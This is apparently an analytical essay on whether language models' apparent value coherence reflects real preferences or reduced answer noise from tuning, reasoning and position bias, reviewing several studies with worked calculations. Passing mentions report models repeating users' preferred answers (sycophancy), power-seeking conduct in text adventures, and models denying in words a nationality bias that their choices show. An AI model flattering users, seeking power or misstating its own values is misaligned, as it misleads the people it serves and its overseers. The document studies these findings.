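A base model learns to continue text by millions of different writers, so when a question has several reasonable answers, it tends to spread its probability over them. Preference tuning gives it a different target. Raters compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a reward model that turns their judgements into a score, $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. In the standard version, the goal is to find the response probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

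$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ stands for the starting probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows why tuning narrows the range of answers. Tuning multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In a forced choice, it adds $(r_A-r_B)/\beta$ to the log-odds of answering A. Suppose the starting model answers A 60% of the time and the reward model scores A half a point higher than B. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds rise from 0.4 to 5.4, and the tuned model answers A 99.6% of the time. With no penalty, the model would maximize its reward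 by always giving the highest-scoring response, however small its lead.

Whether the ranking also changes depends on what the reward measures. Suppose raters prefer familiar-sounding text, so that the reward is $\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$. The solution is then $\pi\propto\pi_0^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$, which is the same as sampling from the starting model at a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$. If $\alpha/\beta=2$, five responses with starting probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% end up with 67%, 28%, 4%, 1% and 0.1%. The effective number of responses, measured as the exponential of the entropy, falls from 4.0 to 2.2, but their order stays the same. Applied to forced choices, this kind of tuning would raise decisiveness and lower the cycle rate without changing the model's preferences.

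The reward could instead track how desirable the outcomes are. If $r_A-r_B$ equals $v(x)-v(y)$ for some scale of desirability $v$, then a small enough $\beta$ makes the tuned model's choices follow $v$, even if the starting model's choices were cyclic. The tuned model then really does choose by one ranking, even though the ranking came from the raters, so it would be odd to dismiss its coherence as an artefact. Output entropy can fall whether tuning sharpened an old ranking or supplied a new one, so lower entropy cannot show which happened.

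### How narrow the answers are

For *Artificial Hivemind*, the largest recent measurement, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real user queries with no single right answer. They picked 100 of these and sampled 50 responses to each from every model at temperature 1. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of responses to the same query. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas random pairs of responses to different queries had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

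That baseline of unrelated pairs is too low, because two answers to the same query share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of their similarity does come from repeated ideas. Jiang and colleagues now describe their unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. Neither team has a matched set of human responses, which would show how much repetition is normal.

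Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so these figures probably overstate how similar responses are in general.

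All these figures describe finished assistants, and training data could have caused the repetition before any tuning. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base models with their tuned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output. When asked for random numbers, the tuned models favoured 7. In rock-paper-scissors, where the safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time, they became almost fully predictable in some states of the game. The base models consistently did better at these tasks and at original creative writing.

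West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on common benchmarks tended to be worse at answering randomly. Answers can therefore become less noisy as capability rises, even when the task doesn't involve values and the user has asked for randomness.

However, tuning does not seem to erase the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, which drops every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, but 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that changes to training should be part of the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may be bad at increasing diversity, and found that changing the prompt reliably increased it. So a model can give a very stable answer to one wording of a question and still readily give other answers when the prompt changes.

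### Sameness within a question, across questions and across models

Forced-choice tests can pick up several kinds of sameness, and only some of them affect the cycle rate. Let $Q$ be a prompt drawn at random from such a test, with every pair of options appearing in both orders, and let $Y$ be the letter that the model answers. The overall entropy of the letters splits into two parts,

$$H(Y) = H(Y\mid Q) + I(Y;Q).$$

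$H(Y\mid Q)$ is the output entropy, averaged over prompts. $I(Y;Q)$, the mutual information, measures how much the letter depends on the prompt. A model that chooses A or B by coin toss has an output entropy of one bit and no mutual information. A model that follows a ranking without error has zero output entropy and one bit of mutual information, because it must answer A to half the prompts and B to the other half. A model that always answers A has zero for both. Tuning that drives output entropy to zero could therefore produce either a model that follows a ranking without error or one that ignores the options.

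*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines how two versions of a small Qwen model choose between a short-term and a long-term option under various deadlines. For some deadlines, only the short-term option can deliver in time, so there is a rational answer. Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning, made graded but incoherent choices when reasoning was off. A later version, specialised for direct answers, made choices that the paper describes as "positionally polarized", meaning that they split according to which option came first. Its answers were more extreme but did not reflect a clearer preference about time.

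Moral choices provide the opposite case, in which a model ranks options consistently without strongly favoring one answer. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five assistants which of two moral violations was worse and read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer. Each set of questions covered seven moral principles, giving 21 pairs. In 36 of 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more likely answer on every pair, which would happen in about one set in 400 if the answers were arbitrary. But the model also gave at least 90% probability to the higher-ranked side of every pair in only 8 of the 60 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's choices fitted one ranking in 9 of its 12 sets but never reached the 90% threshold. Assistants evidently differ a lot in how strongly they favor one answer.

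Low-entropy answers to one set of prompts may also fail to carry over to another. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the two options in every pair, either the model's ranking changed or its choices fit a ranking in only one of the two orders in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even GPT-5.2, the most stable model, showed one of these changes in three of its six comparisons.

Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 71% to 82% between the responses of different models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in a product description for iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as possible reasons. Since models also give similar responses on tasks where values hardly matter, the convergence of utilities that Mazeika and colleagues report may be one instance of a more general similarity.

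Sharper answers alone could not have produced that convergence. If two models disagree about which outcomes are better and tuning doubles all their utilities, they still disagree just as much. Mazeika and colleagues compare models by cosine similarity, which stays the same when all utilities are doubled. Convergence requires a common influence on how the models rank outcomes, such as similar training data or raters with similar tastes.

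### What the temperature check covers

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the randomness of the answers affects their results by fitting utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures. The mean utilities from different temperatures correlated above 0.99. The number of samples per question mattered more than the temperature.

| Temperature | Choice probability | Cycle rate, one answer per pair | Best possible accuracy on single answers |
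|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 8.8% | 90.3% |
| 1.5 | 81.6% | 15.0% | 81.6% |

The cycle rate changes more than tenfold across these rows, but the fitted utilities would still correlate almost perfectly. The study reports the correlation but not the cycle rate or accuracy at each setting.

A strongly tuned model may also pass the check because changing the temperature has little effect on its answers. The model in the earlier example, which answered A 99.6% of the time, would still do so 93.7% of the time at temperature 2. Both of the tested models are fairly capable chat models, so it remains unclear whether the weakest models' cycles would disappear at a lower temperature. Testing this would require deliberately adjusting the temperature across models.

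### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) removed most of the sampling noise by setting the temperature to 0, and still found a great deal of inconsistency. Their test is based on an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, except in unusual cases.

The researchers started from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and kept those with a property that could vary in degree, which excluded sums of money and yes-or-no policies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. For instance, a generator might go from poor to excellent. To check that the steps were in order, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare them in pairs, look for unintended differences between neighbouring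 steps and rank all seven at once. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed these checks.

Each step then competed against the same 30 comparison statements. The researchers ran every pair 20 times, ten in each order, which came to about 420,000 questions per model. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, $p_1$ to $p_7$. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall:

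$$p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_7.$$

The average across 16 configurations was 59.5%. When the models compared the steps of a ladder directly with each other, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They evidently understood which step was better, but their choices often didn't reflect this when they compared the steps with outside statements.

The scores also did not rise steadily with size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Nano scored 25.3%, the larger GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1%, and the full GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from capability. They add that smaller models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

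Low entropy doesn't guarantee a consistent order, as the book of fixed but arbitrary answers showed. GPT-5.4, for example, gives firm answers to single questions and still fails most of its curves. But strict monotonicity requires more than transitivity. Suppose step 4 beats a comparison statement 90% of the time and step 5 beats it 80% of the time. The curve fails, but there is no cycle because both steps beat the statement more often than not. A cycle appears only if the win rate falls from above 50% to below it, so that step 4 beats the statement, the statement beats step 5, and step 5 beats step 4.

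The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* even allows such a fall, because each option has its own variance. For example, step 4 could have a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while step 5 has a higher mean of 2.2 but a standard deviation of 2. Against a statement with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, step 4 would win 92% of the time and step 5 only 84%. A curve can therefore fail and still fit the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues use.

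A temperature of 0 also exaggerates small differences in preference. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of choosing step 4 over some statement and a 49% chance of choosing step 5 over the same statement. At temperature 0, it will always choose step 4 but never step 5. If this happens with the options in both orders, the win rate drops from 1 to 0 even though the underlying preference has barely changed. Some of the failures probably come from comparisons where the model is nearly indifferent.

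### How flat curves pass

A tie between neighbouring steps counts as a pass, so a completely flat curve always passes. A coherent model can produce a flat curve, since it should reject all seven steps on the ladder if the comparison statement is far better than any of them. But the curve then doesn't show whether the model orders the steps correctly.

The number of ties depends on how finely the win rates can vary. If all seven are different, only one of their 5,040 possible orders never falls. If each win rate is either 0 or 1, there are 128 possible strings and eight of them never fall, from seven 0s through every possible switch point to seven 1s. Random answers would therefore pass 6.3% of the time in the 0-or-1 case and 0.02% of the time with seven distinct values. (At temperature 0 a win rate can also be one half, when the model follows position instead of content. With three possible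 values, 36 of 2,187 strings pass, or 1.6%.)

Saturation, meaning win rates that sit at 0 or 1, also hides real dips. For example, a curve with win rates of 0.61, 0.66, 0.72, 0.70, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.85 fails because the fourth is 0.02 lower than the third. If the model had the same preferences but always gave its more likely answer, all seven win rates would be 1 and the curve would pass.

Ajayi and colleagues report a second score that can be used to estimate how often flat curves pass the strict test. It uses the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether the win rate rises significantly with the step, so a flat curve cannot pass it. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly, the lowest share of any configuration. Since 42.0% of its curves did not rise significantly and only 19.9% failed the strict test, at least 22.1%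 must have passed the strict test without a detectable rise. Ajayi and colleagues also describe its average curve as notably flat. Across all 16 configurations, the correlation between the strict score and the share of significant rises, calculated from their figures, is about −0.54.

Saturation can't explain why the full GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.4-Mini, since it should have helped the full model. But it could explain some of the differences between topics. Ajayi and colleagues found much higher strict scores for outcomes about life and species than for personal freedom or religion, and argue that noise would have affected all topics equally. But noise affects scores most when the alternatives are close, so it would affect all topics equally only if they had the same number of close alternatives. If saving a life beats most of the comparison statements at every step, those curves will be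 flat and will pass. The topic scores also rest on very few ladders: four for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion.

### A base model and its tuned version

This study's most direct evidence about tuning comes from GLM-4.5, an open-weight model that Ajayi and colleagues tested as a base model and after tuning. The table shows results for the tuned version without reasoning.

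| | GLM-4.5 base | GLM-4.5 tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Isotonic R² | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a significant rise | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy in predicting held-out trials (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| Source of the win rates | answer log-probabilities | 20 answers at temperature 0 |

Isotonic R² measures how closely a curve follows the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls. A value of 1 means a perfect fit. The two versions are nearly equal on this measure, although their strict scores differ by almost 70 points. The example curve with the dip of 0.02 has an isotonic R² of 0.995 and still fails the strict test, so a base model whose curves rise with many tiny dips would get a high isotonic R² and a low strict score.

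The difference in scoring methods, shown in the last row of the table, is a serious problem for the comparison. Reading log-probabilities gives win rates that can take almost any value, so the smallest dip is visible and ties are rare. Deterministic answers round each win rate to 0, one half or 1. Even if tuning had changed nothing, the two scoring methods could have produced a large gap in the strict score. The base model's 10.1% is about 500 times the rate at which seven distinct values would fall in the right order by chance, which is hard to reconcile with having no preferences.

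The AUC values support the same conclusion. AUC is the probability that a fitted regression gives a higher score to a trial in which the model chose the ladder statement than to one in which it didn't. Uncertain choices limit how high it can go. If win rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, even a perfect regression would reach only 0.83. The tuned version's 0.942 is possible only because its win rates bunch near 0 and 1, while the base model's 0.794 doesn't require bunching.

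The direction of the base model's trend is unclear. Ajayi and colleagues fit a rising step function and a falling one to each curve and keep the better fit, so the 0.964 could come from curves that fall. In their appendix, they describe the base model's trend as running in the wrong direction. Yet they test only for rising trends and find significant ones in 87.4% of the same curves, and they describe the average curves as generally rising for every configuration except Opus 4.6. A rise with small dips therefore seems more likely. If the curves did fall, tuning would have reversed the model's ranking, and saturation would explain little of the gap. A direct comparison of ladder steps could have settled this, but the researchers lacked the hardware to run it on the base model.

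Because the weights are public, it would be simple to compare the two models fairly, either by reading the tuned version's log-probabilities too or by converting the base model's probabilities to hard answers in each order of the options. If most of the 69-point gap disappeared, tuning would mainly have made the answers sharper, whereas a gap that mostly remained would mean tuning had improved the model's ranking of the options.

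### Does reasoning remove noise or change the ranking?

Many assistants can write out their reasoning before they answer. Ajayi and colleagues ran six of them both with and without this reasoning.

| Model | Strict score, reasoning off | Strict score, reasoning on | Significant rises, off | Significant rises, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
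| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict score by 17 to 33 points in the GPT-5.4 family and by 2 to 4 points for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super, but lowered it by almost 9 points for GLM-4.5. The conclusion that reasoning matters more than size therefore depends heavily on one family of models. The prompt also differed, because the reasoning version told the model to take its time. The GPT-5.4 runs had an output limit of 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the others. If that limit included the reasoning, the largest gains came from very short reasoning.

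The share of significant rises fell for all six models. More flat curves would lower this share and raise the strict score, so part of the improvement may again be due to saturation. Reasoning can also add inconsistency, as it did for GLM-4.5, possibly because the model writes a separate argument for each step of the ladder. Its argument for step 5 may depend on something it didn't consider at step 4.

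If reasoning only reduced noise, a model would keep its ranking and follow it more reliably. Tests with gambles can distinguish this from a change in the ranking, because the options have a known scale. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a sure sum $S$ or a chance $p$ of winning $G$, and fitted the choices with

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \sigma(\tau\,\Delta EV + b),\qquad \Delta EV = pG-S,$$

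where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. Here $\tau$ is a slope and not a temperature, so a larger value means sharper choices. A change in $b$ moves the point at which the model switches from the sure sum to the gamble. Pure noise reduction would make the curve steeper and leave its midpoint, $-b/\tau$, where it was.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply at $\Delta EV=0$, as an agent that cares only about the average payoff would. Tak and colleagues also tested the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness and transitivity, and found that models with reasoning satisfied them more often across families and sizes. They describe reasoning as pushing models towards maximising expected value, which changes how they choose as well as how reliably. A lot of this change may come from arithmetic. A model that writes down $0.1\times\$100=\$10$ and compares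 the result with $5 will make very orderly choices because it is good at applying a rule, but it has no such formula for comparing a horse with a carbon tax.

Reasoning also didn't make models' rankings of the options stay the same across prompts. When Tak and colleagues told models to feel even mild fear, the models never chose to gamble, and reasoning made them more responsive to such instructions. Always taking the sure sum and always maximising expected value are both coherent policies, so a model can be consistent under each prompt but rank the options differently from one prompt to another.

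The exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* provide another hint. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another, and found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In an online discussion of the paper, Mazeika said that the rates were much closer to 1 when models reasoned first, and that one could see this as a difference between quick and considered values.

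Less noise could not have that effect by itself. The researchers model the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$ as $a_X\ln N+b_X$. If the weight on the number of lives, $a$, is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = \exp\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}}}{a}\right).$$

Halving the noise doubles $a$ and both values of $b$, so the ratio stays the same. For the rate to fall from 10 to 2, the gap between the two values of $b$, relative to $a$, has to shrink to 30% of its former size. Reasoning might reduce the weight the model gives to nationality or increase the weight it gives to the number of lives. Either way, some choices must reverse. For example, a model with a rate of 10 prefers saving one Japanese life to saving five American lives, but at a rate of 2 it prefers saving the five.

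Mazeika gave no figures for the size of the change. The change would fit with another observation in the paper, that a model may deny valuing one country's lives above another's when asked directly. Reasoning may let the model recognise that the question is about equal treatment and answer as it was tuned to. Its choices would then be more consistent with its stated views, though not necessarily with the choices it makes without reasoning.

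The ladder data could show how common such reversals are. One could take each pair on which a model gave the same answer in all 20 trials without reasoning and check whether it still gives that answer with reasoning on. If reasoning only reduces noise, nearly all of these answers should stay the same, and most changes should occur on pairs where the model had wavered or chosen an option by its position.

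## What correlations with general capability can and cannot show

More capable models are usually also newer, more heavily tuned, and trained to reason before answering. A correlation between coherence and MMLU scores therefore combines the effects of capability with the effects of these other differences.

### Three causes of one correlation

One explanation, the values account, is that capability brings coherent values. As a model's picture of the world becomes more detailed, it also comes to represent how good or bad each outcome is, and its choices start to follow a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues favour this account. The error account is that weak models have rankings as orderly as strong models do, but misunderstand more questions and answer more erratically. The post-training account is that capability has no direct effect on coherence, and the two rise together because heavy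 tuning both raises a model's benchmark scores and makes its choices more consistent.

All three accounts predict that coherence on value questions rises with benchmark scores, but their predictions differ for factual questions and base models. Forced choices about facts, such as which of two cities has more people, can produce cycles just as value questions can.

| Account | Value questions | Factual questions | Base models |
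|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Rankings become more orderly, beyond what fewer errors would produce | Cycles fall as knowledge improves, but the trend need not match the one for values | Coherence rises with capability, if values form in pretraining |
| Error | Cycles fall while the underlying rankings stay equally orderly | Cycles fall about as much as on value questions of equal difficulty | Coherence rises with capability |
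| Post-training | Cycles fall with the amount of tuning | Cycles fall too if tuning sharpens all answers, but not if it only teaches values | Little or no trend |

A fall in cycles on factual questions would not be informative by itself, because more capable models know more facts whether or not their values are more coherent. The size of that fall is useful when compared with the size of the fall on value questions.

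Base models would give the clearest test of the post-training account, and they differ enough in capability to allow one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 27 base models on a dozen capability benchmarks. A single factor explained 78.3% of the variance in scores, and its rank correlation with training compute was 96.5%. If coherence stayed flat as this factor rose, post-training would be the likely cause of the trend among chat models. If coherence rose too, the values and error accounts would both remain possible.

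The accounts can also be true together. Tuning could give a model a new ranking while better comprehension helps the model to apply it.

### Why holding capability fixed does not settle it

Researchers who suspect a confound often hold it fixed statistically. Suppose one wants to know whether larger models are more coherent for some reason other than their capability. Write $S$ for the coherence score, $M$ for model size and $C$ for capability. The correlation between size and coherence with capability held fixed is

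$$r_{SM\cdot C}=\frac{r_{SM}-r_{SC}\,r_{MC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{MC}^2)}}.$$

Suppose capability correlates with coherence at 0.75 and with size at 0.8, and size correlates with coherence at 0.6. The numerator of the partial correlation between size and coherence is then $0.6-0.75\times0.8=0$, so the two are uncorrelated after controlling for capability.

Both accounts predict that the correlation between model size and coherence falls to zero when capability is held fixed. On the values account, if size raises capability and capability gives a model coherent values, holding capability fixed removes the effect of size on values. On the error account, doing so removes the effect of size on errors. The calculation uses only the three correlations among size, capability and coherence, and these can be identical in both cases, so a zero doesn't show that coherence is only a by-product of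 being good at answering questions.

A correlation that remains after controlling for capability is also hard to interpret, because every benchmark measures capability imperfectly. Suppose coherence and some other score have only capability in common, and each correlates with it at 0.8. If MMLU correlates with true capability at 0.9, holding MMLU fixed still leaves a correlation of 0.25 between coherence and the other score. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that coherence is independent of capability.

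Controlling for the amount of post-training would be more useful. If post-training explains the link between capability and coherence, the link should then disappear. But developers rarely publish enough about their training to allow this, and the amount of post-training is hard to express as one number.

### Twenty models that had to do the work they chose

Wang and colleagues provide the best replication of the trend so far. Their 20 models came from ten providers and scored between 12 and 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which they used because many of the models are close to the top of MMLU. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 synthetic ones, which made 900 pairs. In another, they chose between tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, with 720 pairs drawn from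 nine industries. A model wrote its choice on the first line and then had to answer the question or start the task. (Wang and colleagues stopped the GDPval work after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.)

On the Quora questions, the logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.67 with the index, and the rank correlation was −0.65. Preference strength, the average distance of fitted choice probabilities from 50-50, correlated with the index at 0.51 for Quora and 0.55 for GDPval. So the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found with hypothetical outcomes also appears when a choice commits the model to doing something.

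Position bias can produce cycles even when a model's underlying preferences are consistent. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in a random order and counted cycles without averaging the choices over both orders, so a habit of picking the first option adds randomness to the choices. A model might prefer one task strongly enough to pick it 76% of the time when position has no effect. If the first position adds 400 Elo points, the model picks that task 97% of the time when it comes first and 24% when it comes second, or 60% overall. Llama-3.3-70B had a bias of 964 points on GDPval, which would reduce the 76% to 50.5%. Its choices could form cycles nearly as often as random choices would, even if its underlying ranking were perfectly consistent.

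To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues removed every model with a bias of 200 points or more in either direction.

| Test | Models left | Correlation with the index | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Quora, strong position bias removed | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| GDPval, strong position bias removed | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

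The Quora trend weakens, and its rank correlation is no longer statistically significant. The GDPval trend mostly disappears. Before this filtering, the GDPval cycle rate had correlations of −0.41 to −0.63 with six alternative indices, four covering all 20 models and two covering only 15 or 16. A narrower range of capability can't explain much of the drop, because the 13 remaining models still score from 16 to 57. But with so few models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.70 to 0.35 by the usual approximation, so the data are compatible with no trend and also with one as strong as in the full Quora set.

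Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the GDPval result. They still regard the unfiltered figures as more representative, because they consider cycles caused by position bias incoherent too. But a model can lose its position bias without changing how it ranks the tasks, so we can't tell from the unfiltered figures whether the rankings themselves became more orderly.

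Almost all the models removed for bias answered without reasoning (all six in the Quora analysis and six of the seven in the GDPval analysis). On GDPval, models that could reason had an average bias of 101 points, compared with 417 for the others. Reasoning also correlates with capability in this sample, since the six lowest-scoring models all answered without it and the six highest-scoring ones could all use it. Models learn to reason largely in post-training, so post-training may explain some of the correlation with capability.

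The preference-strength result avoids the problem of position bias, because Wang and colleagues subtract that bias before computing preference strength. But preference strength, like μ-decisiveness, would rise if more capable models merely followed the same preferences more reliably.

Their finding on tedious work is open to the same doubt. Models chose between a shorter version of a task and one twice as long, and the task was either tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, or creative, like inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger gap between how often they chose the shorter tedious task and how often they chose the shorter creative one. Among the nine models that always reason, this gap correlated with the index at 0.83, and the stronger models more often chose both shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones. If weaker models have the same preferences but answer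 more randomly, their choices on both kinds of task would be closer to 50-50 and the gap would be smaller. Among models without reasoning, mainly the choices on tedious tasks changed with capability. A decrease in randomness explains this less well unless those models were nearly indifferent to the length of creative tasks.

The choice of capability index made little difference to the Quora result. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation with six other measures and got correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. One of the six was the model's release date, which had a correlation of −0.69. A release date can't make choices coherent, so it must stand in for things that changed over time, such as model size, training data, tuning and reasoning. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim that any of these measures causes the trend.

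They also list the lack of base models as a limitation, because it prevents them from testing which preferences come from pretraining. They argue that many of the preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't obviously explain them. That argument is about what the models prefer, so it doesn't show whether tuning made their choices more consistent.

### Would coherence pass the safetywashing test?

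A related problem is that developers can advertise a higher score on a safety benchmark as progress on safety even when the score rose only because the model became more capable. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and propose to detect it by measuring how strongly scores on a benchmark correlate with general capability.

They put the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capability benchmarks into a matrix $B$ and rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, $PC_1$, and the capability score of model $i$ is

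$$\text{capability}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i.$$

The last step is to compute the Spearman rank correlation between this score and the safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average among the 26 chat models they tested.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. It was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking conduct in text adventures, so more capable models tended to behave somewhat worse there. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge are more likely to measure capability than benchmarks of propensities (what a model tends to do), but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the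 correlation.

*Safetywashing* treats a strong correlation with general capability as a warning that a benchmark may be redundant, and coherence scores would probably be flagged. In *Utility Engineering*, utility model accuracy correlates with MMLU at 75.6%, which is higher than the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. The rank correlation for the Quora cycle rate is about the same size as that average. The comparison is rough because both figures rely on one index instead of a factor drawn from many benchmarks. Six of *Safetywashing*'s 12 authors, including Ren, Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks, later co-wrote *Utility Engineering*, which treats a strong correlation with capability as a sign that values emerge with scale.

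The two positions are compatible. *Safetywashing* is about whether a rising score represents progress on safety beyond what scaling would bring anyway, and *Utility Engineering* doesn't offer coherence as a safety goal. If values do emerge with scale, coherence should correlate strongly with capability. The sycophancy benchmark shows that real tendencies can follow capability closely. Its correlation with capability is −66.8%, meaning that more capable chat models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, but sycophancy is still distinct from capability.

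Still, the test shifts the burden of proof. Ren and colleagues describe the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two measures capture different things because they have different names. "Coherent values" and "skill at answering forced-choice questions" could be two names for the same thing. To show that they differ, researchers would need to find equally capable models that differ in coherence, and show that coherence predicts some behavior among them.

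Their analysis of calibration shows how a score can absorb capability through its formula. A calibrated model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. It correlated with accuracy at 95.5% among chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%. If $P$ is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence $c$, the Brier score splits into

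$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[P(1-P)\big].$$

The left-hand term is calibration error. The right-hand term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy.

This second term has the same form as $e(1-e)$, the cycle rate of a model with a fixed ranking and an error rate of $e$. A cycle rate computed from single answers therefore partly reflects reliability, just as the Brier score partly reflects accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend benchmarks that exclude capability by design. They don't think asking researchers to control for it is enough, because later work tends to drop such controls.

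Not every score computed from a model's utilities rises with capability. Mazeika and colleagues had each outcome rated for how much power it would give an AI, and correlated these ratings with the models' utilities. The correlation with coercive power fell as capability rose, but the correlation with non-coercive power was moderately high at all levels of capability, with no trend. If the utilities of weak models were mostly noise, they should correlate poorly with any rating. The steady correlation therefore suggests that even weak models have some order in their preferences. However, noise could have lowered the correlation among weak models while a real change in preferences lowered it among strong ones, leaving no visible trend.

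### Ability and consistency in people

Economists have faced the same question about people. Several experiments had found that people with higher cognitive ability are less averse to risk. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this reflected a difference in people's risk preferences or in how much random error their choices contained.

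Random errors can look like a taste for safety. Suppose two people with the same tastes each make ten choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and would take the sure sum three times if they made no errors. Someone who errs on 5% of choices will take it 3.2 times on average. Someone who errs on 30% will take it 4.2 times and appear more cautious, because errors move the average towards five. If the sums are changed so that people with these tastes would take the sure sum seven times without errors, the averages are 6.8 and 5.8, and the person who errs more appears bolder.

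Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of the Danish population choice tasks that varied this bias. The correlation between ability and risk aversion was negative or positive depending on the task. In a working-paper version, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013) also fitted a model that let people differ in how randomly they chose, and found no significant relation between ability and risk aversion. They concluded that ability is related to random decision-making, not to risk preferences.

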